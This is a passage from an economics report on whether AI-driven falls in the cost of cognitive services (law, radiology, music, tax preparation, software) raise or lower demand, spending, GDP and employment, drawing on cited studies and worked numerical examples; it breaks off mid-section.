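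Filings in 2025 were 80% above the earlier average. Even if AI caused the whole increase, demand may still be inelastic. If AI had cut the total cost of preparing a lawsuit by 90%, the elasticity would be only about 0.26. If the cost fell by only half, because plaintiffs still pay court fees and give up weeks of their time, the elasticity would be about 0.85. Demand would be elastic only if the cost fell by less than about 45%.

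Demand is still responding, since people without lawyers had already filed 29,323 suits in 2026 by May. But some of these plaintiffs would have hired a lawyer before, so not all of the increase is new demand. People who sue without a lawyer are also not winning more often, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. If people learn that these suits usually fail, the number of filings could fall again.

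Every suit also creates work for the other side. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. A company usually hires lawyers to respond, so a plaintiff's free AI can increase paid legal work. Shah and Levy also found that self-represented cases now include more motions, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. Judges have to read these motions, and courts can't easily add judges, so delays may eventually limit how much litigation people want.

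Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) calls services "contest goods" when buyers care about how much they have compared with their rivals. Suppose a company's benefit from legal work depends on its share of all the legal work that companies buy. If every company doubles its use, nobody's share changes, and an extra hour of work raises a company's share by only half as much as before. Companies will therefore pay half as much for that hour. Twice the quantity at half the price leaves spending unchanged, which is an elasticity of exactly 1.

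Cheaper services reduce spending in some contests but not in others. Once both sides in a lawsuit have made every good argument, more legal work hardly affects the verdict, so spending on law shrinks as the work gets cheaper. In a war, the larger force may almost always win, so each side keeps buying. Forethought also counts marketing and cybersecurity as contests. A company whose rivals use AI to write more advertisements has a reason to do the same, even though customers have no more attention to give. Such rivalry can keep spending high without leaving the rivals better off. On Upwork, digital marketing, brand strategy and sales-lead generation all gained share in the year to early 2026, but by less than half a percentage point each.

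Licensing rules also protect lawyers' prices. Richmond notes that regulation stops AI from doing many parts of legal work. The price of a draft contract can therefore collapse while lawyers' fees for signing it off or arguing in court stay high. This may partly explain why corporate and contract law gained share on Upwork.

### Medical images

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. AI programs now flag abnormalities in large numbers of scans, but American hospitals offered a record 1,451 training places for radiologists in 2025, 5.2% more than the year before. Makridis and Johnston, writing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, take this as a sign that AI works alongside radiologists rather than replacing them. However, the number of training places reflects what hospitals expected to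 need when they planned them, and doesn't show whether readings became cheaper or patients had more scans.

Even a large fall in the price of a radiologist's reading would increase demand only slightly, because the reading is only part of what a scan costs. Suppose a scan costs $400, of which $80 pays for the reading. If AI cuts the price of the reading by 90%, the whole scan becomes 18% cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5 for scans, patients would have about 10% more scans. The number of readings would also rise by about 10% in response to the 90% price cut, so the elasticity for readings would be about 0.04.

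Doctors order scans and insurers pay most of the cost, so the saving may not reach anyone who decides how many to order. Rules on who may make a diagnosis can also keep a radiologist involved where a program could do the work alone.

Demand could also grow because the service gets better. Gans argues in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that when a machine takes over part of a job, the worker can give more attention to what remains. A radiologist who spends less time on routine images can think longer about difficult diagnoses, and other doctors may then ask for more scans and consultations at the same price. A lawyer who no longer has to review documents could likewise offer better advice on strategy. Gans warns that either profession could instead end up with less work and fewer workers.

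### Music

In music, supply has grown without a matching rise in demand. By October 2026, the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). These tracks drew only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI-generated music were fraudulent, with people uploading tracks and using automated plays to collect royalties. At that rate, real listeners' plays of AI-generated tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

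Poor sound quality does not seem to be the reason. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% could not reliably tell AI songs from a human-made one in a blind test. Many people dislike the idea of AI music, though, and 45% of streaming users wanted to filter it out. In a follow-up survey, Deezer (2026) found that 74% of streaming users believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but the company's data showed that 57% of people had some.

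Deezer holds down demand for AI tracks by leaving them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It removed more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. AI tracks would presumably get more plays on a service that promoted them.

Songs made with AI would still compete for a fixed amount of listening time. A music subscriber already pays nothing extra to play another song, so AI reduced the cost of making music without reducing the price of hearing it. Forethought argues that the time something takes to consume often matters more than its price, and that people would pay to avoid watching most films.

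AI music can reduce musicians' income even if total listening stays the same, because streaming services divide royalties according to plays, and each AI track that people listen to reduces the share paid to other artists. A study by CISAC, which represents authors' and composers' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028. Composers for advertisements and games may be more exposed than recording artists, because their customers can save money by generating music instead of commissioning it.

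### Output and jobs across industries

We can't tell from individual services whether AI has increased demand for a whole industry, because clients who stop hiring one kind of worker may hire another. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used records that cover nearly all American employers. They used the jobs people did in each state's industries before the pandemic to measure how exposed those industries were to AI. For example, an industry in Texas can be more exposed than the same industry in Oklahoma if more of its workers are programmers. They then compared how output and employment changed through 2024 in more and less exposed industries.

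Output rose by 7% where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. In their ProMarket article, Makridis and Johnston put the increase at roughly 10% by 2024, and found that employment rose by 3.9% and total wages by 4.8%. The effect on jobs depended on the kind of exposure. Employment rose by about 4% where a person had to work with the AI. It did not change significantly where AI could do tasks alone, and total wages there fell slightly.

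According to the ProMarket figures, output per worker rose by about 6%. In Bessen's model, a 3.9% rise in jobs would then require a demand elasticity of about 1.7, which would be strong evidence for the Jevons paradox.

That figure is probably too high for the country as a whole. When an industry becomes more productive in one state than in another, it can win customers from the other state, which raises its output without raising national demand. The model also assumes that employers pass on all their savings in lower prices. Makridis and Johnston find that workers received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output and that firms kept the rest as profits. If prices fell by less than productivity rose, the elasticity would have to be higher than 1.7, so something other than cheaper output may have helped these industries grow.

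The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI caused the gains, which began in 2021, well before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to earlier tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, but few companies had used such tools for long by then. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cautions that jobs exposed to AI also differ from others in ways that mattered during those years, such as how easily people could do them from home and how much employers over-hired during the pandemic. Comparing the same industry across states removes some but not all of these differences.

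Labour's share of output also fell by less than the five percentage points the ProMarket article reports. If labour started with 60% of output, a 10% rise in output and a 4.8% rise in the wage bill would lower its share to about 57%. The data end in 2024, and AI can now do alone much of the work that needed a person then, so more jobs have probably moved into the group where higher output brought no extra employment.

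## Cognitive work that households do for themselves with AI

Sales and payrolls leave out the work people do for themselves. A growing number of Americans, for example, sue without a lawyer. Others ask a chatbot to prepare a tax return, explain a lease, interpret a blood test or teach a child algebra. They may use more accounting, law, medicine and tutoring than before while paying almost nothing for it. Economists call this household production, in which a household combines its own time with things it has bought to make a service it could have paid someone else to provide.

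### Buying a service or making it at home

In 1965 the economist Gary Becker proposed counting people's time as part of the price of what they consume. Coyle retells one of his examples, shaving, in *Do-it-yourself digital* (2019). When safety and electric razors became available, men stopped walking to the barber and waiting for a shave. Barbers turned to cutting hair. Their recorded productivity did not rise, although shaving had become far more productive.

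The same reasoning applies to a tax return:

full cost = money paid + hours of own time × value of an hour

Suppose an accountant charges $300 to prepare a tax return, and the client spends an hour collecting papers and answering questions. Preparing the return without help would take the client ten hours. With a chatbot that costs $20 a month, it would take 15 minutes.

| Way of preparing the return | Full cost if an hour is worth $20 | Full cost if an hour is worth $40 |
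|---|---|---|
| Accountant | $320 | $340 |
| Alone | $200 | $400 |
| Chatbot | $25 | $30 |

Without the chatbot, people whose time is worth less than about $33 an hour do their own taxes and everyone else hires an accountant, so higher pay makes people more likely to hire one. With the chatbot, higher pay makes people more likely to do their own taxes, because typing for 15 minutes takes less time than dealing with an accountant.

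Mistakes can change which option is cheaper. If the chatbot adds a 5% risk of a $2,000 penalty, its expected cost rises by $100, but it is still much cheaper than the accountant. In a lawsuit over $100,000, however, lowering the chance of winning by 5 percentage points has an expected cost of $5,000, which may be more than a lawyer's fee. Households therefore have most reason to replace professionals in routine matters with little at stake.

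### How services have moved between home and market

*What do we do in Post-industrial Society?* (Gershuny 2005) explains that people want more travel, entertainment and clean clothes as they get richer, but often buy a car, a television and a washing machine instead of train tickets, cinema tickets and laundry services, and do the remaining work themselves. Jonathan Gershuny had called this the self-service economy in a 1978 book. His account differs from that of Daniel Bell, a fellow sociologist, who argued in 1974 that richer households spend more of their income on services, so service workers would become the dominant class.

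Shops also passed work on to their customers. In Britain, unpaid time spent on shopping and related travel rose from 25 minutes per adult per day in 1961 to 52 minutes in 2001, as people drove to supermarkets and picked goods off the shelves. Paid work in shops and out-of-home leisure fell from 27 to 18 minutes. But paid work in medicine and education rose from 32 to 44 minutes, and Gershuny's table lists no unpaid work for either.

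Buera and Kaboski (2012), in *The Rise of the Service Economy*, offer an explanation for this difference. In their model, each person can train in only one specialty and is an amateur at everything else. In a 2009 version of the paper, they give the example that only accountants can use professional skill on their own taxes. As people get richer, they want more complex services, at which amateurs are worse, so they buy more from specialists. This fits the United States after 1950, when services' share of output rose by about 20 percentage points and industries with many college-educated workers accounted for the whole increase.

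Higher pay also led families to buy services they had once provided themselves, such as childcare and cooking, because time spent at home meant giving up more income. Cheap appliances had the opposite effect, leading families to do more for themselves. In a 2006 version of the paper, Buera and Kaboski found that industries with home substitutes, including laundries, buses, and ice and dairy retailers, accounted for nearly three quarters of the decline in low-skill services.

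People also value having things done their own way. Someone who drives their own car, for example, can leave at any time instead of following a bus timetable. When a service is expensive, the savings from buying it outweigh this convenience, but as costs fall, the savings shrink and households start providing some services themselves. Buera and Kaboski's examples include home dialysis, insulin injections and self-study language courses.

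For most of the last century, the forces pushing work from households to the market were stronger overall. In *The Rise of Services*, Buera, Kaboski and Zhao (2019) fitted a model of this kind to American data and accounted for the full rise in services' share. The main causes in the model were the growing scale of service production, demand for services that need skill, and technology that favoured skilled workers.

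Complex services stayed in the market mainly because households lacked the specialised knowledge to provide them for themselves. AI weakens this reason, because a household can now use legal or medical knowledge without anyone in it having studied law or medicine. Gershuny suggested a similar change in 2005, in which video links or "simulacra" of live providers might replace face-to-face consultations by 2020.

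### What people do with chatbots at home

Most use of consumer chatbots is personal. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that 69% of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,908 American users, in which more than 80% used AI to look for information, 55% for practical guidance and 40% for technical help. These categories include questions that people might once have taken to a professional, but also many that they would have typed into a search engine or never asked.

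To find out how AI changes what households do, Blank and colleagues studied the browsing histories of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to classify websites as productive (such as education, job search and shopping) or leisure (such as social media and games).

Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in ways that also affect their browsing. The researchers therefore predicted each household's adoption from how much time it spent in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on sites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform. They then compared how browsing changed in households with high and low predicted adoption.

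Adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold and left total time on productive tasks, including time spent on ChatGPT itself, unchanged. The browsing data do not show how much people got done, so the researchers estimated it with a model of how people divide their time, fitted partly to changes in browsing when it rained. They concluded that adopters became 76% to 176% more efficient at productive online tasks.

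The direction of this result is plausible, but the size is hard to believe. By the end of 2024, about 16% of households had tried ChatGPT, and it took up 0.4% of all browsing time. If adopters browsed as much as other households, they spent only about 2.5% of their browsing time on it. The method also magnifies small errors, because a large difference in 2021 browsing (one standard deviation) raised adoption by only 2.5 percentage points. Some of the sites most exposed to ChatGPT were for schoolwork, which many children did online in 2021. If the controls did not fully account for the return to classrooms, some of the shift towards leisure came from that return rather than from AI.

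The study also doesn't cover phone use or anything people do offline. The decline in browsing was concentrated on sites that are mostly free, such as search engines and news. The decline is therefore evidence that AI speeds up work households already did for themselves, but it provides little information about how often they have stopped paying an accountant or tutor.

### What free AI is worth to its users

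Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what they actually pay. To estimate it for AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for a sum of money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate the average payment that users would require.

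| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

By July 2026 the surplus had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

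These sums are far larger than what consumers pay for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI at $14.2 billion in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by three of the same researchers that the surplus was $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue.

Most of the surplus goes to a minority of users who value AI highly. In March 2026, 12% of people turned down even $500. If every user valued AI at the median of $11.48 a month, the annual surplus would be only about $16 billion. The true average could be higher than the estimate, which counts no one's valuation above $500.

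The offers were hypothetical, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Nearly half of the users also used AI for work, so part of the surplus comes from using it on the job rather than from household production. The figures support the claim that free AI is worth many billions of dollars a year to Americans, but they do not measure how much paid cognitive work it has replaced.

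### Why GDP can fall when people are better off

In the tax example, suppose a household whose time is worth $40 an hour switches from the accountant to the chatbot. Its spending on tax help falls from $300 to $20. If nothing else changes, GDP falls by $280, because the accountant earns $300 less and the AI company earns $20 more. But the household is $310 better off, since it keeps $280 and saves 45 minutes, worth $30.

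The accountant loses $300 of income but gets back the hours that the return would have taken. If we add up everyone's gains and losses, the payments cancel out, leaving the time that the household and the accountant save, minus the cost of running the AI. The total is positive as long as the AI is cheap to run, though the accountant may well be worse off.

GDP can recover if the household spends its $280 on restaurant meals and the restaurants can find the staff to serve them. The household then has both the tax return and the extra meals, but the national accounts record less tax help and more restaurant meals, as if it had given up one for the other.

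National accounts leave out most services that households produce for themselves, partly because these have no market price. Coyle cites official estimates that unpaid household production in the United Kingdom was worth £1,019 billion in 2014, compared with £1,817 billion of production in the main accounts. The economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1947 that part of America's measured growth came from businesses taking over work that families used to do. Coyle argues that digital tools are now moving some work back to households, which makes growth look slower than it is.

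### How price indexes treat the switch

Statisticians usually build a price index by comparing the price of the same product at two dates. In the example, the accountant still charges $300, so the measured price of tax preparation does not change. Statisticians add the chatbot to the index as a new product and follow its price only from then on, so the index misses the fall from $300 to $20.

Statisticians calculate real consumption by dividing spending by a price index. If a household replaces a $300 accountant with a $20 chatbot and the index doesn't change, measured consumption of tax help falls by 93%, even though the household filed the same return. If statisticians treated the two services as the same, they would instead record a 93% fall in price and no change in quantity. That would overstate the fall in price if the chatbot's work is worse or if the accountant also takes responsibility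 for mistakes.

Price indexes can rise even as software gets better. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that software prices have gone up, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. Unless statisticians adjust fully for such improvements, they count some of the resulting price increase as inflation.

Even with better price data, a falling spending share is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that people have had enough of cognitive services or that they use far more of them than before. If the household in the example spends $60,000 a year, the share that goes to tax help falls from 0.5% to 0.03%. The household can then ask the same chatbot hundreds of legal and medical questions during the month at no extra charge.

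Some national accountants reply that GDP was meant to measure production at market prices, not welfare. Coyle answers that this defence works only for GDP in current prices, because adjusting for inflation means deciding whether a new product is better than an old one, which is a judgement about welfare.

Some statistical offices publish separate accounts for household production, but AI makes one of the usual methods unreliable. That method multiplies the hours people spend by a market wage, so a tax return that takes 15 minutes with a chatbot is valued at $10 if the wage is $40 an hour. Counting finished returns and applying an accountant's price would value the same return at $300. The second method is better for work that people would otherwise have paid for, but it would greatly overvalue questions they ask only because the answers are free.

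Economic forecasts mostly leave out the cognitive work that households do for themselves with AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), for example, assigns no value to AI in household production because such production lies largely outside GDP.

Households buy little legal or accounting work themselves, so the direct effect on total spending is small. Spending on medicine and education is much larger, but insurers and governments pay much of the cost. A patient who pays $30 towards a $300 consultation saves only $30 by asking a chatbot instead. Patients may still prefer the chatbot because it answers at once, and then most of the money saved goes to the insurer.

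## How cheaper cognitive services spread through firms and trade

A family that never hires an engineer or an accountant still pays for their work when it buys a car. When cognitive work gets cheaper, most households therefore see the savings, if at all, as somewhat lower prices for cars, houses and hospital care.

### From the design office to the car showroom

Suppose AI cuts the cost of design, accounting and software by 90%, and every firm passes on its savings in full. The table shows hypothetical costs per $100 of sales.

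| Product | Design, accounting and software | Parts and materials | Everything else | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and materials | $10 | $30 | $60 | 12.9% |
| Cars | $10 | $60 | $30 | 16.7% |
| Houses, without land | $5 | $40 | $55 | 9.6% |
| Hospital care | $15 | $20 | $65 | 16.1% |

A parts maker saves $9 on its own cognitive work. It also buys $30 of parts from other parts makers, whose prices have fallen by 9%, which saves another $2.70. All of them can then cut their prices again, which saves a further $0.81, and so on. The savings add up to $9 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about $12.90. A carmaker saves $9 on its own cognitive work and $7.70 on parts, so car prices fall almost twice as much as they would from the carmaker's own savings on design and software alone. Hospitals spend more on their own staff and less on supplies, so they gain less from their suppliers' savings.

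For any product,

fall in price = sum over all inputs of (input's share of cost × fall in the input's price)

Each industry has one such equation. Because the equations depend on one another, economists solve them together with the Leontief inverse, a table of how much each industry must produce, directly and through its suppliers, for every dollar of final sales.

A house buyer also pays for land. If land makes up a third of the price and does not get cheaper, the 9.6% saving on construction lowers the price of the whole house by only 6.4%. Where planning rules limit building, buyers may bid up the price of land with the money they save, in which case landowners receive most of the gain.

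### How much more cognitive work firms would buy

The example assumes that firms use the same amount of design and software per car as before. If the price elasticity of demand for cars is 0.5, a 16.7% price cut raises sales by about 10%. Carmakers and their suppliers then buy 10% more cognitive work at a tenth of the price, so their spending on it falls by 89%. The work, like the radiologist's reading of a scan, is too small a part of the final price for its own price to affect demand much.

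But firms can also change how they work. A carmaker might test thousands of designs on a computer and build fewer prototypes, and a builder might pay for more detailed plans and waste less timber. If σ measures how readily firms switch between cognitive work and their other inputs, *s* is the share of cognitive work in the product's cost, and *e* is the price elasticity of demand for the product, then

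price elasticity of demand for cognitive work = σ(1 − *s*) + *es*

The formula is the same as the one for households, except that the product's price elasticity replaces the income elasticity. For cars in the example, *s* is 0.19 once suppliers' cognitive work is included. With *e* at 0.5, the elasticity of demand for cognitive work is about 0.09 if σ is 0, 0.5 if σ is 0.5, and 1.3 if σ is 1.5. Firms' ability to reorganise their work therefore matters much more than how strongly car buyers respond to price. The expense records from Ramp suggest that some firms may already be finding new uses for cheap cognitive work.

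### Counting by purchases or by value added

Economists can measure the size of a sector by what households buy or by how much value the sector adds. A $100 basket of groceries counts as food under the first method. Under the second, perhaps $15 goes to farming, $35 to manufacturing and $50 to services, including the shop, the haulier and their accountants. A $100 restaurant meal might include $5 from farming, $15 from manufacturing and $80 from services. A household that switches from the groceries to the meal moves $100 of purchases into services but only $30 of value added.

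Elasticities estimated from final purchases therefore differ from those estimated from value added. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, estimated both for the United States since 1947. The elasticity of substitution between agriculture, manufacturing and services was about 0.85 for final purchases and close to zero for value added. Income effects explained most of the change in final purchases, while prices mattered more for value added. People switch fairly easily between a meal at home and a meal out, but both need farming, processing and services in proportions that don't change much.

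Jobs follow value added, so a forecast of employment in law or accounting needs an elasticity estimated from value added. In the running example, where the price of cognitive services falls 90%, their share drops from 30% to 12% if σ is 0.5 and to about 4% if σ is 0. An estimate for all services together may not hold for cognitive services, because firms can sometimes use these in place of materials or stock. Still, a σ estimated from household purchases will probably understate how much the share of value added changes.

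### When savings do not reach buyers

Competition forces firms to pass on lower costs. A firm without close rivals can keep part of the saving, and a monopolist with a straight-line demand curve passes on only half of any fall in its unit cost. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) highlight market power among AI suppliers, at the start of the supply chain.

Suppose a law firm pays staff $1,000 to review a set of contracts, and an AI system could do it for $50 of computing. If several suppliers offered equally good systems, the price would fall towards $50. A sole supplier could charge $950, and the law firm would still buy. The reviewers would lose the work, the firm's client would save at most 5%, and the supplier would make a $900 profit. If that supplier were foreign, most of the profit would also leave the country.

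Even if firms at each stage of the supply chain keep only a small part of the savings, these amounts add up. In the car example, suppose the market power of AI suppliers and professional firms limits the fall in design, accounting and software prices to 45%. If parts makers and carmakers then each keep a fifth of their own savings, car prices fall by about 6% instead of 17%.

The evidence is mixed on how much of the benefit firms pass on to customers. Customers received most of it in Nordhaus's long-run data, but firms kept most of it in Makridis and Johnston's recent figures. Competition has made older AI models very cheap, but fewer companies can supply the best models, so those companies could retain market power.

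Some prices respond slowly for other reasons. A hospital that receives a fixed fee for each operation keeps its savings until the insurer or government lowers the fee. A company may also keep its accounting department the same size and ask it for more reports, so its customers pay as much as before.

### Productivity in 65 American industries

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected productivity gains from AI in 65 industries and combined them in a model of the whole economy. They found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to American total factor productivity growth over the next decade. The projected gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work.

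The method starts from individual tasks. In a related study of seven rich countries, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, calculated

industry gain = gain per exposed task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

They estimate a 30% gain per task. In finance, software and professional services, 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed to AI, compared with 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. They expect 30% to 60% of American firms to use AI in their core business by 2034. If half of firms use it, productivity rises over the decade by nearly 10% in an industry with 65% of its tasks exposed, and by 3% in one with 20% exposed.

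Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Miracle or Myth?*, describe the total as the sum of three parts:

- The direct part is the gain within each industry.
- The input-output part comes from cheaper supplies, as when a factory benefits from its bank's and software supplier's gains.
- The Baumol part is usually negative, because industries with small gains take up a growing share of spending.

In the main US scenarios of that earlier version, AI added only 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. In the 2026 version, the Baumol part stays small if σ is large enough or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

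The effect also stays small because the assumed change is small. If productivity rises 10% in one industry and 3% in another, the first becomes only about 6% cheaper relative to the second. At a σ of 0.5, that would lower the share of cognitive services from 30% to a little over 29%. We can therefore infer little from this result about a 90% fall in price.

The 30% gain per task may well be too low by now. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* bases it on seven studies of work done between 2020 and 2023, which found gains of 37% on average, or 31% without the studies of coding. Some of those studies reported time saved, which understates the increase in output, because a worker who needs 40% less time per task can finish 67% more tasks in the same time. When all the results are converted to output, the average gain is 57%, or 41% without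 coding. AI agents can now finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which no tool in those experiments could do.

### Why it helps to let workers leave

Filippucci and colleagues prove that, in a simple model where labour is the only input, an economy would grow more slowly if workers stayed in the sectors with the fastest productivity growth. Baumol's argument can seem to imply the opposite. The running example illustrates their result. In it, cognitive services start with 30% of spending and workers, become ten times as productive, and have a σ of 0.5.

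| | Workers can move | Workers stay where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Relative price of cognitive services | a tenth | a hundredth |
| Their share of spending | 12% | 4% |
| Their share of workers | 12% | 30% |
| Rise in real consumption | 58% | 37% |

If all lawyers and programmers stay in their occupations, the country produces ten times as many legal opinions and programs and no more of anything else. Buyers will buy that many only at a far lower price, so lawyers and programmers earn a tenth of what other workers earn. If they can change occupations, some of them build houses or care for patients, and everyone gets more of the things that AI has not made cheaper. The model leaves out retraining and unemployment, which could offset part of the extra gain from changing occupations.

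Moving is especially important where few firms compete for displaced workers or where training takes years. Those obstacles would make the price of cognitive services and the pay of the people who supply them fall more steeply than you would expect from σ alone.

### Which Australian industries gain and lose workers

*Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) models the Australian economy with 45 industries and 97 occupations. For each task, a firm chooses the cheapest of a worker, a worker with AI, and equipment with AI. AI's advantage varies randomly from task to task around a level set by the occupation's exposure. The model holds the total number of jobs fixed, so it can show where people work but not whether AI causes unemployment.

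The main elasticities of substitution are 0.5 between tasks, 0.5 between tasks and buildings or vehicles, and 0.9 between the goods that households buy. Firms use their ordinary purchased inputs in fixed proportions. After roughly twenty years, firms use AI to help workers with 46.7% of the tasks people did before and to automate another 9.1%. GDP is 29.8% higher than it would have been, but consumption is only 16.2% higher because the country has to invest much more in equipment and buildings. Labour's share of income falls from 60.0% to 52.4%.

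Output grows in every industry, but the number of workers does not. A positive figure in the table's last column means that an industry ends up with more labour, and a negative figure means that it ends up with less. The figures are contributions to the industry's growth, not percentage changes in its employment.

| Industry | Growth in value added | Part due to the change in labour (percentage points) |
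|---|---|---|
| Machinery and equipment manufacturing | 128% | +59.7 |
| Mining other than fossil fuels | 61% | +9.1 |
| Internet and telecommunications | 50% | +8.6 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 32% | +1.9 |
| Computer systems design | 32% | −0.5 |
| Finance | 25% | −4.1 |
| School education | 16% | −4.2 |
| Health care | 15% | −4.4 |
| Insurance and pension funds | 20% | −8.2 |
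| Public administration | 17% | −8.9 |

Machinery makers gain so much partly because their industry starts small and partly because Lennox and Dixon assume that firms will automate office tasks with equipment similar to the machinery they already buy. If firms mostly need data centres full of imported chips, Australian factories will gain less. Mining gains from higher exports and investment.

In the model, schools and hospitals lose workers because AI raises their staff's productivity more than demand for their services grows. Households must also save a larger share of their income to pay for the new equipment, which leaves less for services that people consume. The job losses depend on the assumption that a single representative household divides its spending in the same way at any income if prices stay the same. If Australians instead want to spend a growing share of their income on health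 and education as they get richer, these industries could keep or add workers.

Trade weakens the link between demand and local jobs, as in computer systems design. In Lennox and Dixon's model, firms need the industry's services to run AI, and this demand raises the industry's output by about 11 percentage points. But the model assumes that foreign companies do two thirds of this design work, and greater use of imports offsets about 5 points of that gain. Imported services and machinery account for 55 cents of every dollar that firms spend on AI services.

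Most of the change happens within occupations. Firms shift tasks that make up about two thirds of current work to AI or to workers using AI, while employment in individual occupations changes by between −22% and +13%. Clerical and administrative jobs fall by 187,000 in a workforce of 17.3 million, and jobs for technicians and tradespeople rise by 124,000.

The GDP gain ranges from 18.3% to 45.9%, depending on how much AI's advantage is assumed to vary between tasks. Changing the elasticities inside firms from 0.25 to 0.75 moves it by only 2.6 percentage points. Lennox and Dixon did not vary the elasticity of 0.9 between consumer goods, although it matters more for which industries gain workers. The exposure scores are uncertain too, because they come from language models' ratings of task descriptions, and nobody has systematically checked those ratings against what firms do.

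### Premature de-professionalization

A small country that exports accounting or software can sell more without lowering the world price, so higher productivity creates jobs there even when world demand is inelastic. But if AI lowers the world price and the country does not adopt AI, it loses customers however well its workers do their jobs.

In the World Bank working paper *Generative AI*, Liu (2024) studies both sides of this with four sectors: agriculture, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. High-skill services are finance, information technology and professional services, which are highly digital and easy to trade. Low-skill services range from shops to construction. Health care and education are also classed as low-skill, despite their many highly trained workers, because they are less digital and harder to trade.

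Labour is the only input, σ is 0.5, and the income parameters are 0.5 for agriculture, 1.4 for manufacturing, 1.6 for high-skill services and 1.8 for low-skill services. Without trade, a sector's share of jobs changes at the rate

(income parameter − σ) × growth of real income − (1 − σ) × growth of the sector's productivity

In the baseline, productivity in high-skill services grows by 2% a year, so their share of jobs rises as long as real income grows faster than about 0.9% a year. AI raises that productivity growth to 3%, and income then has to grow by almost 1.4% a year to keep the share from falling. Since income growth slows as the economy gets richer, the share peaks earlier, at a lower level and a lower income. Liu calls this "premature de-professionalization", after the premature de-industrialization of many middle-income countries, where manufacturing peaked at around 20% of jobs,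 compared with about 30% in rich countries.

In Liu's model, if AI raises productivity growth only in high-skill services, real income after a century is 2.4% higher than without AI. It is 19% higher if productivity growth rises in all four sectors, and 28% higher if AI also creates products that change what people want. The 2.4% figure is low mainly because the model starts with an economy in which 90% of people farm and 1% work in high-skill services. Even at their peak, these services employ only 8% of workers in the baseline, so the figure is a poor guide to countries that already have large professional sectors.

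Service firms in a small country are at risk if AI lowers world prices faster than it raises local productivity. Suppose AI cuts the world price of software work by 90% while local programmers become three times as productive. Each programmer then brings in 30% as much revenue as before, and the firms close unless local wages fall just as far. If local productivity rises tenfold instead, revenue per programmer stays the same and the firms survive. Liu warns that countries that fall behind in both services and manufacturing could end up exporting only commodities, with most people working in farming and low-skill services.

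Such a country is not necessarily poorer overall. In the same model, a farm exporter that already imports its professional services becomes better off when their price falls, because it can buy more of them with the same crops. The countries with the most to lose are those that depend on selling these services for income or plan to grow by selling them.

Relatively few jobs in poorer countries are directly at risk. High-skill services employ 13% to 20% of workers in high-income countries but at most 4% in lower-middle-income and low-income ones, and no more than 3% even in India and the Philippines. In poorer countries, these services matter more for exports and as a reason to get an education. If young people no longer expect graduates to find well-paid work, fewer of them may study.

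AI could also help poorer countries compete. It lowers language barriers and can raise productivity. In one experiment that Liu cites, where most of the staff worked in the Philippines, it raised the productivity of call-centre staff by 14% on average and that of new and less skilled staff by 34%. But the advantage lasts only as long as clients want people to answer calls.

### When half the workforce is informal

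In much of Latin America, about half of workers have informal jobs, outside tax and labour law. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models what happens there when the price of imported AI falls by 1%. In the model, formal firms make tradable goods using capital, workers and AI. Informal firms supply local goods and services using only labour, and each additional worker adds less output than the one before.

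Two elasticities determine the result. The first measures how easily formal firms can replace workers with AI, and is 1.5 when replacement is easy and 0.8 when AI mostly helps workers. The second measures how readily households switch between formal and informal goods, and is 0.95 in the baseline and 1.5 in an alternative.

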